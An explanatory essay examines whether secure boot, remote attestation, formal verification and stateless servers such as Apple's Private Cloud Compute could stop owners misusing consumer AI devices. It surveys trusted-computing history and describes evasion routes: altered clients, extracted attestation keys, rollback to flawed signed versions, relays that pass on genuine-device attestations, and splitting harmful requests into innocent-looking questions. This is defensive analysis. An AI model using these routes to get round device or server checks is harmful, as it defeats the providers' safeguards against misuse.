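# Hardware trust chains and formal verification as limits on the misuse of consumer AI devices

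## The proposal and the concepts behind it

An AI-access device is a consumer device, such as a phone, laptop or dedicated assistant, that its owner uses to access a large AI model. The model usually runs on servers in a data centre, so the device sends speech, text or images to it over the internet and presents the reply. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is preparing a dedicated assistant. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, reported a leak that describes a movable speaker with no screen, possibly with cameras and other sensors. Telecompaper's *OpenAI prepares 'donut' size AI speaker for launch in 2027* (2026) puts the expected price above $300.

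Companies that run large models forbid some uses, such as fraud and weapons development, but some device owners will attempt them anyway. The most common defence, according to the forum post *Preventing AI Misuse*, is to keep the model behind an API, an interface through which outside programs send requests to the company's server. The company then decides who connects and on what terms. It loses that control if the model's parameters leak, as those of Meta's LLaMa did in 2023. An API controls only the server's end of the connection, while a more ambitious proposal also controls the owner's device.

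### The three parts

Under this proposal, the device runs only software that its platform owner has approved. The platform owner is the company that controls the device's signing keys and updates, such as Apple or Google, not the person who bought the device. Secure boot and device attestation carry out this rule. In secure boot, each stage of the start-up process checks the next and halts if it finds unapproved code. In device attestation, the device sends a remote service a signed statement that proves what hardware and software it runs.

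Engineers would also formally verify the most sensitive software. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a precise statement of what it must do, called a specification. The candidates are only the parts that the rest of the phone depends on, such as the code that checks approvals at start-up and the code that protects secret keys.

Finally, the large model stays on a server that performs stateless inference, meaning that it runs the model on a request and keeps nothing about the request after replying. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a working example. Keeping the model off the device limits misuse because the owner cannot copy it. The lack of records protects the owner's privacy but does not limit misuse. It may even make misuse harder to limit, because the server cannot connect a request with earlier ones.

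There are other ways to build such a product. NCC Group (2024), a security consultancy, compared open designs, with buttons that owners can reassign and on-device computing that they can access, with locked or cloud-based ones, and found both benefits and risks. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* argues that mechanisms inside AI chips could enforce specific guardrails against misuse while preserving privacy. Cost is part of the case for putting the controls in hardware, because purely cryptographic methods, which could in theory verify some of the same claims about an AI system, remain far too expensive at the scale of AI.

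In the boldest published version, *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2023) proposed hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a formal proof that it obeys the hardware's rules. The proof replaces a company's approval, and checking it takes little computation even when finding it is hard. (One complete checker, for the MetaMath system, takes 300 lines of Python.) They wrote that such systems "can also eliminate misuse". A user could not get a model behind an API to do what it provably cannot do, and a user who downloaded an open model could not make it break the rules of the only hardware able to run it. The claim about open models holds only if every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware takes part, so Tegmark and Omohundro would have the law require it, much as American law requires a drug company to satisfy the Food and Drug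 Administration before it sells a drug.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the powerful programs in their scheme would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. The assistants people use today run on large neural networks, so the three-part proposal is more modest than theirs. It applies formal proof only to the software around the model.

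### Hashes, signatures and the layers of a device

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly construct two files that share a hash, so a hash can be used to identify a specific piece of software.

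A digital signature ties that fingerprint to a signer, who holds two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that signing requires the private key, while anyone with the public key can verify the result. To approve a program P, the platform owner computes its hash H(P) and then a signature s = Sign(private key, H(P)). The device holds the public key. It computes H(P) again from its own copy of the program and runs Verify(public key, H(P), s), which succeeds only if the private key produced s for exactly that hash. According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a properly implemented signature provides evidence of the data's origin and integrity and prevents the signer from credibly denying having signed. The device's owner cannot sign other programs by extracting the public key, because the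 private key never leaves the company. But if the device's owner can make it skip the verification step, it will run those programs without a valid signature.

A valid signature is not evidence that a program is good. *Trusted Computing*, Schoen's (2003) analysis for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, makes the same point about hashes, which distinguish one program from another without indicating whether either is good. Formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that a particular phone is running that program, so the proposal needs both signatures and formal proof.

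Every app runs on top of several layers of software. NIST's *firmware* entry defines firmware as programs and data stored in hardware, typically in read-only memory, that cannot be changed while the programs run. The kernel, the core of the operating system, allocates memory and processor time and controls what each program can access, so a person who controls the kernel can generally read or alter the apps above it.

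In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman opposes the whole idea but clearly explains why control has to reach so far down. Suppose a web service wants to be sure that a browser will not let its user save a film. The service has to check every layer, because a modified kernel could patch the browser as it runs, and modified boot software could patch the kernel at start-up.

The root of trust is the hardware and unchangeable code on which every later security check relies, and no lower layer checks it. One definition in NIST's *roots of trust* entry calls it "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." The National Academies describe it as a small component that measures software and firmware and typically contains the long-term secrets that a system uses to attest to its own condition.

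A broader term is the trusted computing base, which NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines as all the protection mechanisms, across hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. In practice, it means everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim "this phone runs only approved apps", that includes the processor, the start-up code, the kernel and the code that checks signatures. A flaw in any of them can void the claim, so designers try to keep the base small, which also makes it easier to prove correct. The blog post *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* traces this idea to seL4, a pared-down kernel whose developers completed a formal verification in 2009.

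### When the owner is the adversary

Security engineers start from a threat model, a description of the attackers a measure must withstand and the access those attackers have. Ordinary device security protects the owner from outsiders, such as thieves, virus writers and malicious websites. These attackers mostly work over a network or hold the device for a short time, and the owner helps defend it by installing updates and reporting theft.

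A scheme to prevent misuse has to assume that the owner may be the attacker. The owner holds the device lawfully for as long as they like, and can open it, keep it offline, decline its updates, or buy a second one to practise on. In his review of the trusted computing hardware programme, Schoen objected that its designers had deliberately supported threat models that treat the owner as a threat. He called such models the exception in the history of computer security.

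A similar reversal has occurred in business computing. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) observes that when AI runs on a customer's own infrastructure, the model, the data and authority over the system are all on machines the customer operates, which changes who must verify the software before anyone releases sensitive assets to it.

Proofs about software offer less protection when the adversary is the device's owner, who may have the tools to attack it physically. Omohundro, answering a critic online, wrote that such proofs suffice if the adversary can attack only through the designed digital channels, but that physical attacks call for models of the physical device and proofs about those. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers a related problem for the chips in data centres. Cloud companies already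 use trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that keep code and data isolated even from the machine's operator. The paper calls further research into tamper-proofing essential if these are to resist people with unsupervised physical access, which every phone buyer has.

Most buyers intend no harm, but the checks also apply to them. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), which surveys threats to AI on devices outside the data centre, warns that quarantining a healthy drone or interrupting a heart monitor can do as much damage as an attack. It recommends balancing false alarms against missed compromises, and deciding in advance what a disconnected device may keep doing while no one can verify it.

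### Five routes to misuse

An owner bent on misuse has at least five ways to go about it.

The owner can avoid the company's server by running an unrestricted open-weight model locally. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model and run it on suitable hardware. A rule that only approved software runs could prevent this on the locked device, but not on an ordinary computer.

The owner can also alter the client, the program on the device that communicates with the server, to remove the company's limits, such as an age check or a filter. Attestation is meant to expose such changes. As *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* notes, a hash reported by an untrusted application "proves little," so the evidence must come from a layer beneath the client.

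An owner can also extract the keys or tokens that the server uses to recognise a genuine device or a paying account, and use them from another machine that has no restrictions. Schoen described a countermeasure called sealed storage, in which the hardware generates a key from the identities of both the machine and the software requesting the key. Copied data is then useless on another machine or to an altered program on the same machine.

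An owner can also leave the device intact and automate it as a relay, so that it submits requests from other people or programs as its own and sends back the replies. The relevant idea from Schoen's review is secure input and output, a protected hardware path that lets a program distinguish a person at the keyboard from another program imitating one. This path would not detect a machine outside the device that supplies the touches or speech.

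The remaining route needs no technical skill. The owner takes a genuine, unaltered device and asks it for harmful help, perhaps under a pretext.

The table shows which of these routes each of the proposal's three parts could block if its engineers made no mistakes.

| Route | Only approved software runs | Critical software proved correct | Large model stays on a stateless server |
|---|---|---|---|
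| Running an unrestricted model locally | Yes on the locked device; no on any other computer | Supports the lock by ruling out some software flaws | Protects the company's own model from copying; no effect on open-weight models |
| Altering the client | Yes, if the server also demands attestation | Supports the lock; no protection against physical tampering outside the proof's assumptions | Partly: limits enforced on the server survive |
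| Extracting credentials for use elsewhere | Yes, if hardware ties the keys to the device and its software | Could rule out leaks through the code that handles keys | No |
| Automating a genuine device as a relay | Stops automation software on the device; not a machine outside it | Could secure the path from keyboard or sensor to program | No; limits on volume require the server to keep a count |
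| Asking a genuine device for harmful help | No | No, unless someone can specify "harmful help" | No, though the company can screen each request on the server |

The model's location matters more than the table shows. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* discusses models that work only with a secret key held by the device, and distinguishes three outcomes: an attacker copies the locked model, recovers usable parameters, or keeps querying the device. A lock may prevent copying but not the other two. Moving the model to a server puts both the locked copy and the parameters out of the owner's physical reach. Querying remains possible because the product is meant to answer queries.

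The plain harmful request is the hardest case because it passes every integrity check. The signatures are valid, the attestation is accurate and the proved code behaves as its specification requires. Tegmark and Omohundro would close this gap by proving limits on the AI itself, but they put aside the question of how to formalise a requirement like not driving humanity extinct and turned first to easier targets, such as a proof that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. The harm in answering a chemistry question, for example, can depend on what the person asking intends to do with the answer, which is not a property of any software on the device. Screening on the server can catch some such requests one at a time, but if the owner splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, a server that keeps nothing between them cannot connect them.

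### Earlier disputes over who controls a computer

People have been trying for decades to make computers enforce rules against their owners. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge and the best-known critic of trusted computing, traced the ideas behind it in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). He cited a 1972 paper for the US Air Force about a "reference monitor" that supervises all access within a machine, and a 1997 design by Bill Arbaugh, Dave Farber and Jonathan Smith for a trustworthy start-up process. In the mid-1990s, Intel began a programme to put monitoring functions inside its main processors. The first step, a serial number in the Pentium 3, provoked public hostility. Intel then formed a consortium with Microsoft and others, later renamed the Trusted Computing Group.

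Microsoft's own version, Palladium, became public in the last week of June 2002. Anderson's critique, *TCPA / Palladium FAQ* (2002), was online by the 26th. In the scheme it describes, a chip on the motherboard records a hash of the machine's hardware and software at start-up. If the hash matches an approved state, the chip releases the keys to protected programs and data. The chip can also certify that state to an outside party, such as a Disney server, which then sends a film that only the approved player can decrypt. An AI-access device would use much the same arrangement, with access to a large model in place of the film.

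Anderson objected that control of the PC would pass from its owner to "whoever wrote the software it happens to be running." He expected censorship and commercial lock-in. For example, a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office might need signed permission from a thousand clients to move the protected documents they had sent it. Stallman (2002), in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, called the project "treacherous computing". Senator Fritz Hollings proposed a bill to make such hardware compulsory in consumer electronics, but it failed.

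Schoen's review a year later was more measured and more useful for judging the AI proposal. He corrected the popular belief that the new PCs would inherently stop people running the programs of their choice. He thought all four main features could improve security, but he objected to attestation. Developers answered that attestation was voluntary. Schoen replied that owners would face enormous pressure to attest once services began to demand it, and he proposed a remedy called Owner Override. It would let an owner physically present at the machine have it issue an attestation describing whatever software the owner liked. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still expose tampering behind the owner's back, but not changes the owner had made on purpose.

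Schoen acknowledged the drawbacks of Owner Override. With it, nobody can send data to an adversary's computer and still control what the adversary does with it, and game companies cannot use attestation to stop cheats. It would also undermine limits on misuse by the owner of an AI-access device. The device would protect its owner from outsiders as well as before, but it would do almost nothing to stop an owner who had altered the client. Owner Override therefore cannot serve as a compromise between the two sides of the old argument here, because the AI proposal depends on attestation that the owner cannot override, which is the property Schoen wanted to remove.

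On the PC, the critics got most of what they wanted for a while. In a postscript dated 2015, Stallman judged that the resulting chip, the Trusted Platform Module, had totally failed as a way to control the copying of films and music, and he saw no immediate reason to keep it out of a computer. Other devices did restrict their owners. Lettice (2002), in *MS Palladium protects IT vendors, not you*, had already reported Anderson's observation that components of Palladium were shipping in Microsoft's Xbox games console, and by 2015 Stallman counted phones, cars and televisions among the products whose hardware kept owners from changing the software. These products violate the first principle in Stallman's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, that an owner must be able to replace any software that someone else can replace.

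Attestation later returned on phones. Stallman reported that by 2022 Google's Play Integrity service was verifying that an Android phone ran an official version of the system, and that some banking apps no longer worked on GrapheneOS, an independent version. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have extended attestation to web browsing, but dropped it after a public outcry. EFF has since objected to another Google experiment, reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, for much the same reasons Schoen gave in 2003. The experiment allows a company to turn away anyone whose phone runs an independent version of Android, including people who chose it to block trackers and advertisements.

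## The design: how a device accepts only approved software and proves it

The attestation that Schoen and EFF objected to reports on the outcome of an older mechanism inside the device, secure boot.

### From power-on to the first app

When an owner switches on an iPhone, the main processor first runs the boot ROM, code fixed in the chip at the factory that nobody, including Apple, can change afterwards. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the boot ROM contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check the signature on the next program, a bootloader called iBoot. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs and checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the same way before loading it. The cellular modem and the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards keys, each go through a similar process. If a check on the main processor fails, the phone stops,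 and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

Because the boot ROM checks a signature rather than one particular file, Apple can still update all the software that loads after it. However, lecture notes from MIT PDOS, an operating systems research group, point out that nobody can update the boot ROM itself. A mistake in it lasts as long as the chip, and researchers have found several such mistakes.

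Apple designs its own processors, so it can put its public key in the boot ROM. Most makers of Android phones buy processors from companies such as Qualcomm, which sell the same chip with the same boot ROM to many customers. Each phone maker therefore burns a hash of its public key into fuses, which are tiny switches in the chip that change permanently. At power-on, the boot ROM reads the public key that accompanies the bootloader, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they match, the key is the maker's, and the ROM uses it to check the bootloader's signature. An owner can't substitute another key, because its hash would not match.

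From the bootloader onwards, Android phones follow a published design. Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* centres on vbmeta, a small signed file that lists the expected hashes of the other parts of the system. The bootloader checks the file's signature and can then trust its hashes. It loads the whole kernel into memory, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in vbmeta. The system image is too large to check this way at every start, so the maker divides it into small blocks, hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until a single root hash remains. When the phone later reads a block, the kernel recomputes only the few hashes between that block and the root. If the result is wrong, the phone rejects the data and normally restarts, as Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes.

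This scheme assumes that the bootloader is intact. The documentation of U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, lists the bootloader's integrity as out of scope, so even a phone with flawless Verified Boot depends on the boot ROM and the fuses. The vbmeta file can also name another company's key for a particular part of the system, and whoever holds that key can then approve software for that part.

Apps come last, and iPhones and Android phones check them differently. An iPhone runs an ordinary app only if its signature traces back to Apple, although Apple also certifies developers to test their own apps and businesses to distribute apps to staff. Android also requires every app to be signed, but developers sign with their own keys. The signature shows that an update comes from the same source as the original, not that Google approved the app. Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity*,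 part of Android's compatibility rules, strongly recommends but does not require checking even the privileged apps that come with a phone against the chain of trust. An ordinary Android phone therefore does not enforce the proposal's first rule for apps, and a service must use attestation to identify the app calling it.

Many Android phones also let their owners turn off the check on the operating system. The Android Open Source Project's *Device state* distinguishes locked phones, which start only a properly signed system, from unlocked ones, which show a warning and start whatever is installed. To unlock a phone, someone must physically confirm the choice, and the phone then erases its user's data. The project's *Boot flow* assigns green to a locked phone with the maker's system, yellow to a locked phone whose owner has installed their own key, orange to an unlocked phone, and red to a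 phone whose system is corrupt or missing.

Malware cannot unlock the phone, just as it cannot trigger Schoen's Owner Override. But unlike with Owner Override, the phone records whether it is unlocked, and attestation can reveal this to a service. The owner can run any software but cannot pass it off as the official system. The maker of an AI-access device could therefore allow unlocking and still have its server refuse unlocked devices.

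### Old versions with valid signatures

The maker's signature on a program remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the program. Suppose version 9 of a system fixes a flaw in version 8. An owner who wants to escape the lock could reinstall version 8, which still has a valid signature, and exploit the flaw. Malware can do the same. *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker with temporary control of the kernel who installs an older system, restarts the phone into it, and uses its known flaws to gain permanent control, including the ability to disable updates.

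Android counters this with a number called the rollback index. The maker puts an index in each vbmeta file and raises it when an update fixes a security flaw. The phone keeps the highest index it has accepted in storage where it can detect tampering. Different parts of the system can have separate counters, and a locked phone starts an image only if

rollback index[n] ≥ stored rollback index[n], for every counter n.

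A phone that has stored the number 43 will refuse an image numbered 42, even if the image's signature is valid. Many phones keep two copies of the system so they can return to the old one if an update fails. These phones raise the stored number only after the new version has started successfully, because raising it earlier could leave the phone with no working system it is allowed to start.

The counter works only if the maker sets the index, which defaults to zero. Under the published design, unlocking a phone also resets the stored numbers to zero, so on phones that permit unlocking, the counter is a better defence against malware than against the owner.

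Apple decides on its own servers which system versions a device may install. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, a device that is about to install a system sends Apple the hashes of its parts, a random number and the chip's unique identifier. If Apple still permits that version, its server signs an authorisation that includes the identifier, and the device checks the signature whenever it starts. The identifier prevents an owner from reusing the authorisation on another phone, and the random number makes it hard to save one for later. Apple retires a vulnerable version by no longer signing it. Every update therefore needs a connection to Apple, and the company keeps control over which versions its customers can install.

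Both methods stop people from going back to an older version, but neither forces them to update. If an owner declines an update, the phone still starts normally and keeps the flaws in its installed system.

### Recording what started

Secure boot halts unapproved code but produces nothing that a server elsewhere could examine. Measured boot fills that gap. Before each stage starts the next, it hashes the next stage's code and adds this hash, called a measurement, to a register in protected hardware. On a PC, the register is in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the chip that came out of the old trusted computing programme. The update rule is

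new register = H(old register ‖ measurement),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only add another measurement, and the register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

This example uses a toy hash to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Every register value and measurement is a two-digit number. The device updates the register by writing the measurement after the old value and taking the remainder on division by 97. The measurements are 31 for the bootloader, 58 for the kernel and 12 for the system image. In the last column, someone has altered the kernel, so its measurement is 86.

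| Stage | Measurement | Register with the original kernel | Register with the altered kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 00 | 00 |
| Bootloader | 31 | 0031 gives 31 | 0031 gives 31 |
| Kernel | 58, or 86 if altered | 3158 gives 54 | 3186 gives 82 |
| System image | 12 | 5412 gives 77 | 8212 gives 64 |

The system image is identical in both runs, but the final values differ because each value depends on everything before it. Order also matters, so if the original kernel came before the bootloader, the register would end at 45.

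The altered kernel can't remove its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran. But the kernel could record a false measurement of the system image. With the toy hash, a false measurement of 25 after 82 brings the register back to 77. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, nobody can feasibly find a measurement that produces the wanted value. Nothing measures the first stage, so it has to be part of the root of trust.

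Android can use a single hash instead of a set of registers. The phone computes it over all its vbmeta files, which contain or lead to the hashes of the rest of the system, so the hash identifies a particular build. A service that receives the hash in an attestation can look it up in a list of builds it trusts. Google supplies a tool that calculates the hash for the official systems of its Pixel phones. Keeping such a list for every model from every maker, and for every monthly update, is a lot of work, which helps explain why many services let Google judge devices for them.

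### The attestation protocol

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, divides attestation among three roles. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, sets them out. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with known good values, and the relying party acts on the outcome. An AI company can be both verifier and relying party, or it can leave the verifying to someone else. In the simplest case, the exchange goes like this:

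1. The service picks a random number, called a challenge or nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. Protected hardware in the device combines the challenge with the measurement of the software that started, and signs both with a private attestation key: s = Sign(attestation key, H(measurement ‖ challenge)).
3. The device returns the measurement, the signature and a chain of certificates. A certificate is a signed statement about whose public key something is. The manufacturer's root key signs an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate key signs the certificate for the device's key.
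4. The service follows the chain up to a root key that it already trusts, and checks that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
5. The service verifies the signature s, compares the measurement with its list of approved values, and confirms that the challenge is the one it has just sent.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, names three things to check in a device's report: signature, measurement and freshness. The signature prevents anyone from inventing a report. The measurement reveals whether a genuine device is running altered software. The fresh challenge prevents an owner from saving a good report, altering the device and sending the old report again.

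Sokolov tested this on a software imitation of a TPM. A report of a good state passed the check when it answered a fresh challenge. When he changed one measurement to represent a swapped AI model, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference. An old report failed against a new challenge. He also bound a record of an AI agent's action into the signed data, and the check failed when he substituted a forged record. Because the TPM was an imitation, these results support the logic of the protocol but are not evidence that a real chip can keep its key secret from its owner.

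The same binding is useful for requests to an AI service. If the signed data includes a hash of the request, nobody can attach the proof from a harmless request to a different one.

### What an Android phone can prove

Android has two systems for this, which differ mainly in who judges the phone. With key attestation, the service can do it itself. The app obtains a challenge from its server and asks the phone's protected hardware for a new key pair. The hardware returns a certificate chain. According to the security firm A-SIT Plus, the chain includes fields for the root of trust and for the app that asked. The service can learn whether the phone is locked, what system it started, which app requested the key, and whether the key is in a trusted execution environment or a separate security chip.

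Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the certificate chain on their own server, since a compromised phone could approve itself. Developers also have to read the statement closest to the root, because an attacker can use a properly certified key to sign further certificates containing false claims and add them to the end of the chain. They have to check the root too, because some old phones sign attestations with a key published in Android's source code, which anyone could use to forge them.

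Google used to have manufacturers install attestation keys at the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 instead obtain certificates over the network, in a process called remote key provisioning. Google introduced a new root key in February 2026, and Bayton, a site about managing Android devices, reports that remotely provisioned phones have used only this root since April 10. Older phones with factory keys can't switch to it, so services have to trust both roots for now.

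With Play Integrity, Google judges the device and the service receives a verdict. The *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, part of the German interior ministry's plans for a digital identity wallet, relies on both systems. The ministry's documentation notes that a Play Integrity token comes with no chain of certificates to a trusted root. The developer gets the verification key from Google's developer console and has to trust Google for the rest.

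Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines the levels. The table gives their meaning on Android 13 and later.

| Verdict | What the service learns | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | The phone shows signs of attack or compromise, or is an emulator that fails the checks | Anything |
| Basic | A physical Android device has an attestation key that traces back to Google | The phone may be unlocked, run an unofficial system or pass on requests for another machine |
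| Device | A certified phone is locked and started a certified maker's system, with proof from hardware | The system may lack years of security updates |
| Strong | The same, and every part of the system has had a security update in the last year | The phone may lack the latest updates, and some flaws have no fix yet |

By default, a service learns only whether a phone meets the device level, but developers can opt in to the others. The strong level requires recent updates, which excludes owners who decline them but also some honest people. When Google introduced this requirement in May 2025, its *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%, compared with about 0.4% for the device level. Most of the people who account for that difference probably just have an old phone. According to the same document, Google may issue temporary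 verdicts based on other signals when the hardware's evidence is unavailable, so a verdict doesn't always rest on the hardware proof that its definition calls for.

The verdict also shows whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed. Optional fields report whether another app could be controlling the screen, and roughly how many verdicts the app has requested on that phone in the past hour, with a top level of more than 50 standard requests. Both fields could help to expose a phone that someone has automated as a relay, although the screen-control check leaves out accessibility services that Google has approved. A developer can also attach three yes-or-no marks to a phone and read them after the app is deleted and reinstalled. This could let an AI company recognise a phone it had banned without keeping any of the owner's conversations.

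Play Integrity gives the developer a verdict but blocks nothing itself. The developer decides how to respond to a bad verdict, and can ask for extra verification instead of refusing the request.

App makers already use these systems to protect large models. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, runs a gateway between apps and the company's Gemini models. When a developer switches on enforcement, Firebase rejects any request without a valid attestation token. Firebase also prevents replay by accepting each token only once, and it keeps the secret key for the Gemini service on its own servers, where a device owner who takes the app apart won't find it (Firebase, 2026).

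### One request from an iPhone

Apple's equivalent is App Attest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses it on iPhones to protect a server that passes requests to a language model. Mozilla's published source code describes a one-time set-up followed by a signature on each request. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes the checks in detail.

The first time the browser needs the model, it creates a key pair in the Secure Enclave and fetches a challenge from Mozilla's server. Apple certifies the public key, and the browser sends the result to Mozilla. The server follows the certificates to Apple's root and confirms that it issued the challenge. It also checks a hash of the app's identity, a counter that must be zero, and a code that distinguishes an App Store copy from a developer's test version. If every check passes, the server stores the public key.

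When the user then makes a request, the browser obtains a new challenge, combines it with the request and has the Secure Enclave sign both. Mozilla's server verifies the signature with the stored key, checks the challenge, and checks that the counter is higher than last time. It should forward the request to the model only if all three checks pass. An altered copy of Firefox on an otherwise untouched iPhone would fail, because the phone won't produce a valid signature for it.

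App Attest confirms to a service that it is communicating with Apple hardware and a genuine copy of a particular version of its app. Unlike Play Integrity, it gives no graded verdict on the operating system. Macs need an additional check because their owners can relax the system's protections. When Apple extended App Attest to the Mac with macOS 27, it told developers to trust a Mac's key only if an attached code shows that these protections are fully on (Apple, *Secure your apps with App Attest*, 2026).

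Apple also advises developers to let an app "degrade gracefully" when attestation fails, and to assess the risk before blocking anyone. This is sensible for a shop or a game. In a scheme to prevent misuse, though, someone with an altered client can use whatever the server still offers to devices that fail attestation.

### What a valid report leaves open

All of these systems report mainly on how software started. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the kernel and changes the kernel in memory, the file in storage and its measurement stay the same. Android's hash tree doesn't detect this, because it covers data that the phone reads from the system image, not the contents of memory. An exploited phone and an intact one can then send identical reports. Reports about apps become less reliable too, because the protected hardware depends on the running system to identify the app requesting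 a signature. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* acknowledges that someone who modifies the operating system might get round App Attest's restrictions, but calls this difficult and an unlikely source of widespread fraud.

A report also doesn't show what the user intends, so a plain request for harmful help still passes every check. Bicakci similarly points out that when AI scores grant applications, attestation can show which model and scoring rules produced a result, but not that the result was good.

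The attestation key is a more concentrated weakness. Whoever extracts one can sign any report, with any measurement and any challenge, on behalf of devices that don't exist, and the report would pass checks of its certificates, signature, measurement and freshness. The service's remaining defence is revocation, but manufacturers installed Android's older factory keys by the batch, so revoking one also cuts off the honest owners whose phones share it (Android Developers Blog, 2019). Google says it usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, though the number of phones affected can influence the timing. It finds some leaked keys on social media, so a thief who keeps a key private may be able to use it for much longer. The German wallet design lists keys that have leaked without becoming public as a threat that needs its own defences.

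Remote provisioning improves this considerably, because Google can revoke the key of a single phone. Google also says that leaks affect only the older mechanism, because factories don't program the new keys into phones. That removes the factory as a source of leaks, but a determined owner might still be able to extract a key from a chip in their possession, depending on how well the hardware resists physical attack.

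A relay needs no stolen key. It passes the service's challenge to a genuine phone and returns the phone's answer on behalf of another machine. The random challenge stops people reusing old answers, but this answer is new. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Lou asked about a statement in an Apple session that a compromised device can still pass. An Apple engineer replied that someone can set up a device purely to produce attestations from a legitimate copy of an app and pass them to illegitimate copies elsewhere. Lou pointed out that the other devices could not sign later requests with a key they don't have, and the engineer agreed. The genuine phone therefore has to keep signing every request.

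Apple gives the service an approximate number of the keys that an app has certified on one device over the past 30 days. A high number suggests a relay that makes a new key for each customer, but reinstalling the app also raises the number, so it is only a warning sign. A relay could avoid the warning by sending all its customers' requests under a single key, but that key's usage counter would then climb quickly. The server could impose a limit if it stored each counter's last value separately from the model, which can still keep no record of what people ask.

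## The design: keeping the model on a server that stores nothing

A usage counter shows how often a device has called the server, but not what its owner asked. Whether anyone can find out the questions later depends on the server. People mean two different things when they call an AI server stateless.

### Two meanings of "stateless"

One meaning is that the model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Once training has fixed a large language model's parameters, each reply depends only on those parameters, the text the model receives in the current call, and some random numbers that vary the wording. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the app or the server resends the whole transcript with each new message. Chatbots can work this way even when the company behind them stores every conversation.

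In the proposal, stateless inference also means that the company keeps no copies of requests. The software around the model receives each request in readable form and could otherwise copy it to a log, a backup or a training set.

A model without memory won't repeat one customer's words to another unless the company trains on them or adds them to the prompt. This does little for privacy, because staff, hackers and courts can still read whatever the company has stored. If the server stores nothing, they have nothing to read later.

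The two meanings also have different effects on misuse. When a model without memory refuses a request, the person can open a new conversation and try other words, and the model has no trace of the refusal. The company can still find both attempts under one account, but only if it keeps records.

If the server keeps nothing, the device has to store the transcript and send it back with each new message. A filter on the server can then check the whole conversation each time, but only the version the device sends. The owner can start a new conversation at any point, and an altered client could remove the incriminating parts of the old one.

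### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on the phone. Apple can deliver an iMessage without being able to read it, but a model has to work on the unencrypted request, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) reports that it was not yet fast enough for AI at this scale.

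Apple also didn't want to rely on the usual promise not to log requests. Outsiders can't check such a promise, and a company can break it by accident, for example when a new version adds logging or an administrator copies live data during an outage. Apple set five requirements instead.

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even for debugging |
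| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits enforce the promises, which don't depend on outside components such as load balancers |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff can't bypass the protections, even to fix a serious outage |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one chosen person's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system |
| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run that same software |

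To get permission to use the service, the phone proves to Apple that it is a genuine device and receives a batch of credentials, each good for one request. If Apple could recognise a credential when it came back, it would know who had sent the request. Apple therefore uses blind signatures, which let a signer approve a number without seeing it.

In the RSA signature system, the signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The signature on a number m is m^d mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder on division by n. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power e, which gives m again. To get a blind signature, the phone chooses a random m for the credential and a random r to disguise it, and sends Apple m × r^e. Apple signs the disguised number, and the result is

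(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r (mod n).

The phone divides by r and has m^d, a valid signature on a number Apple never saw.

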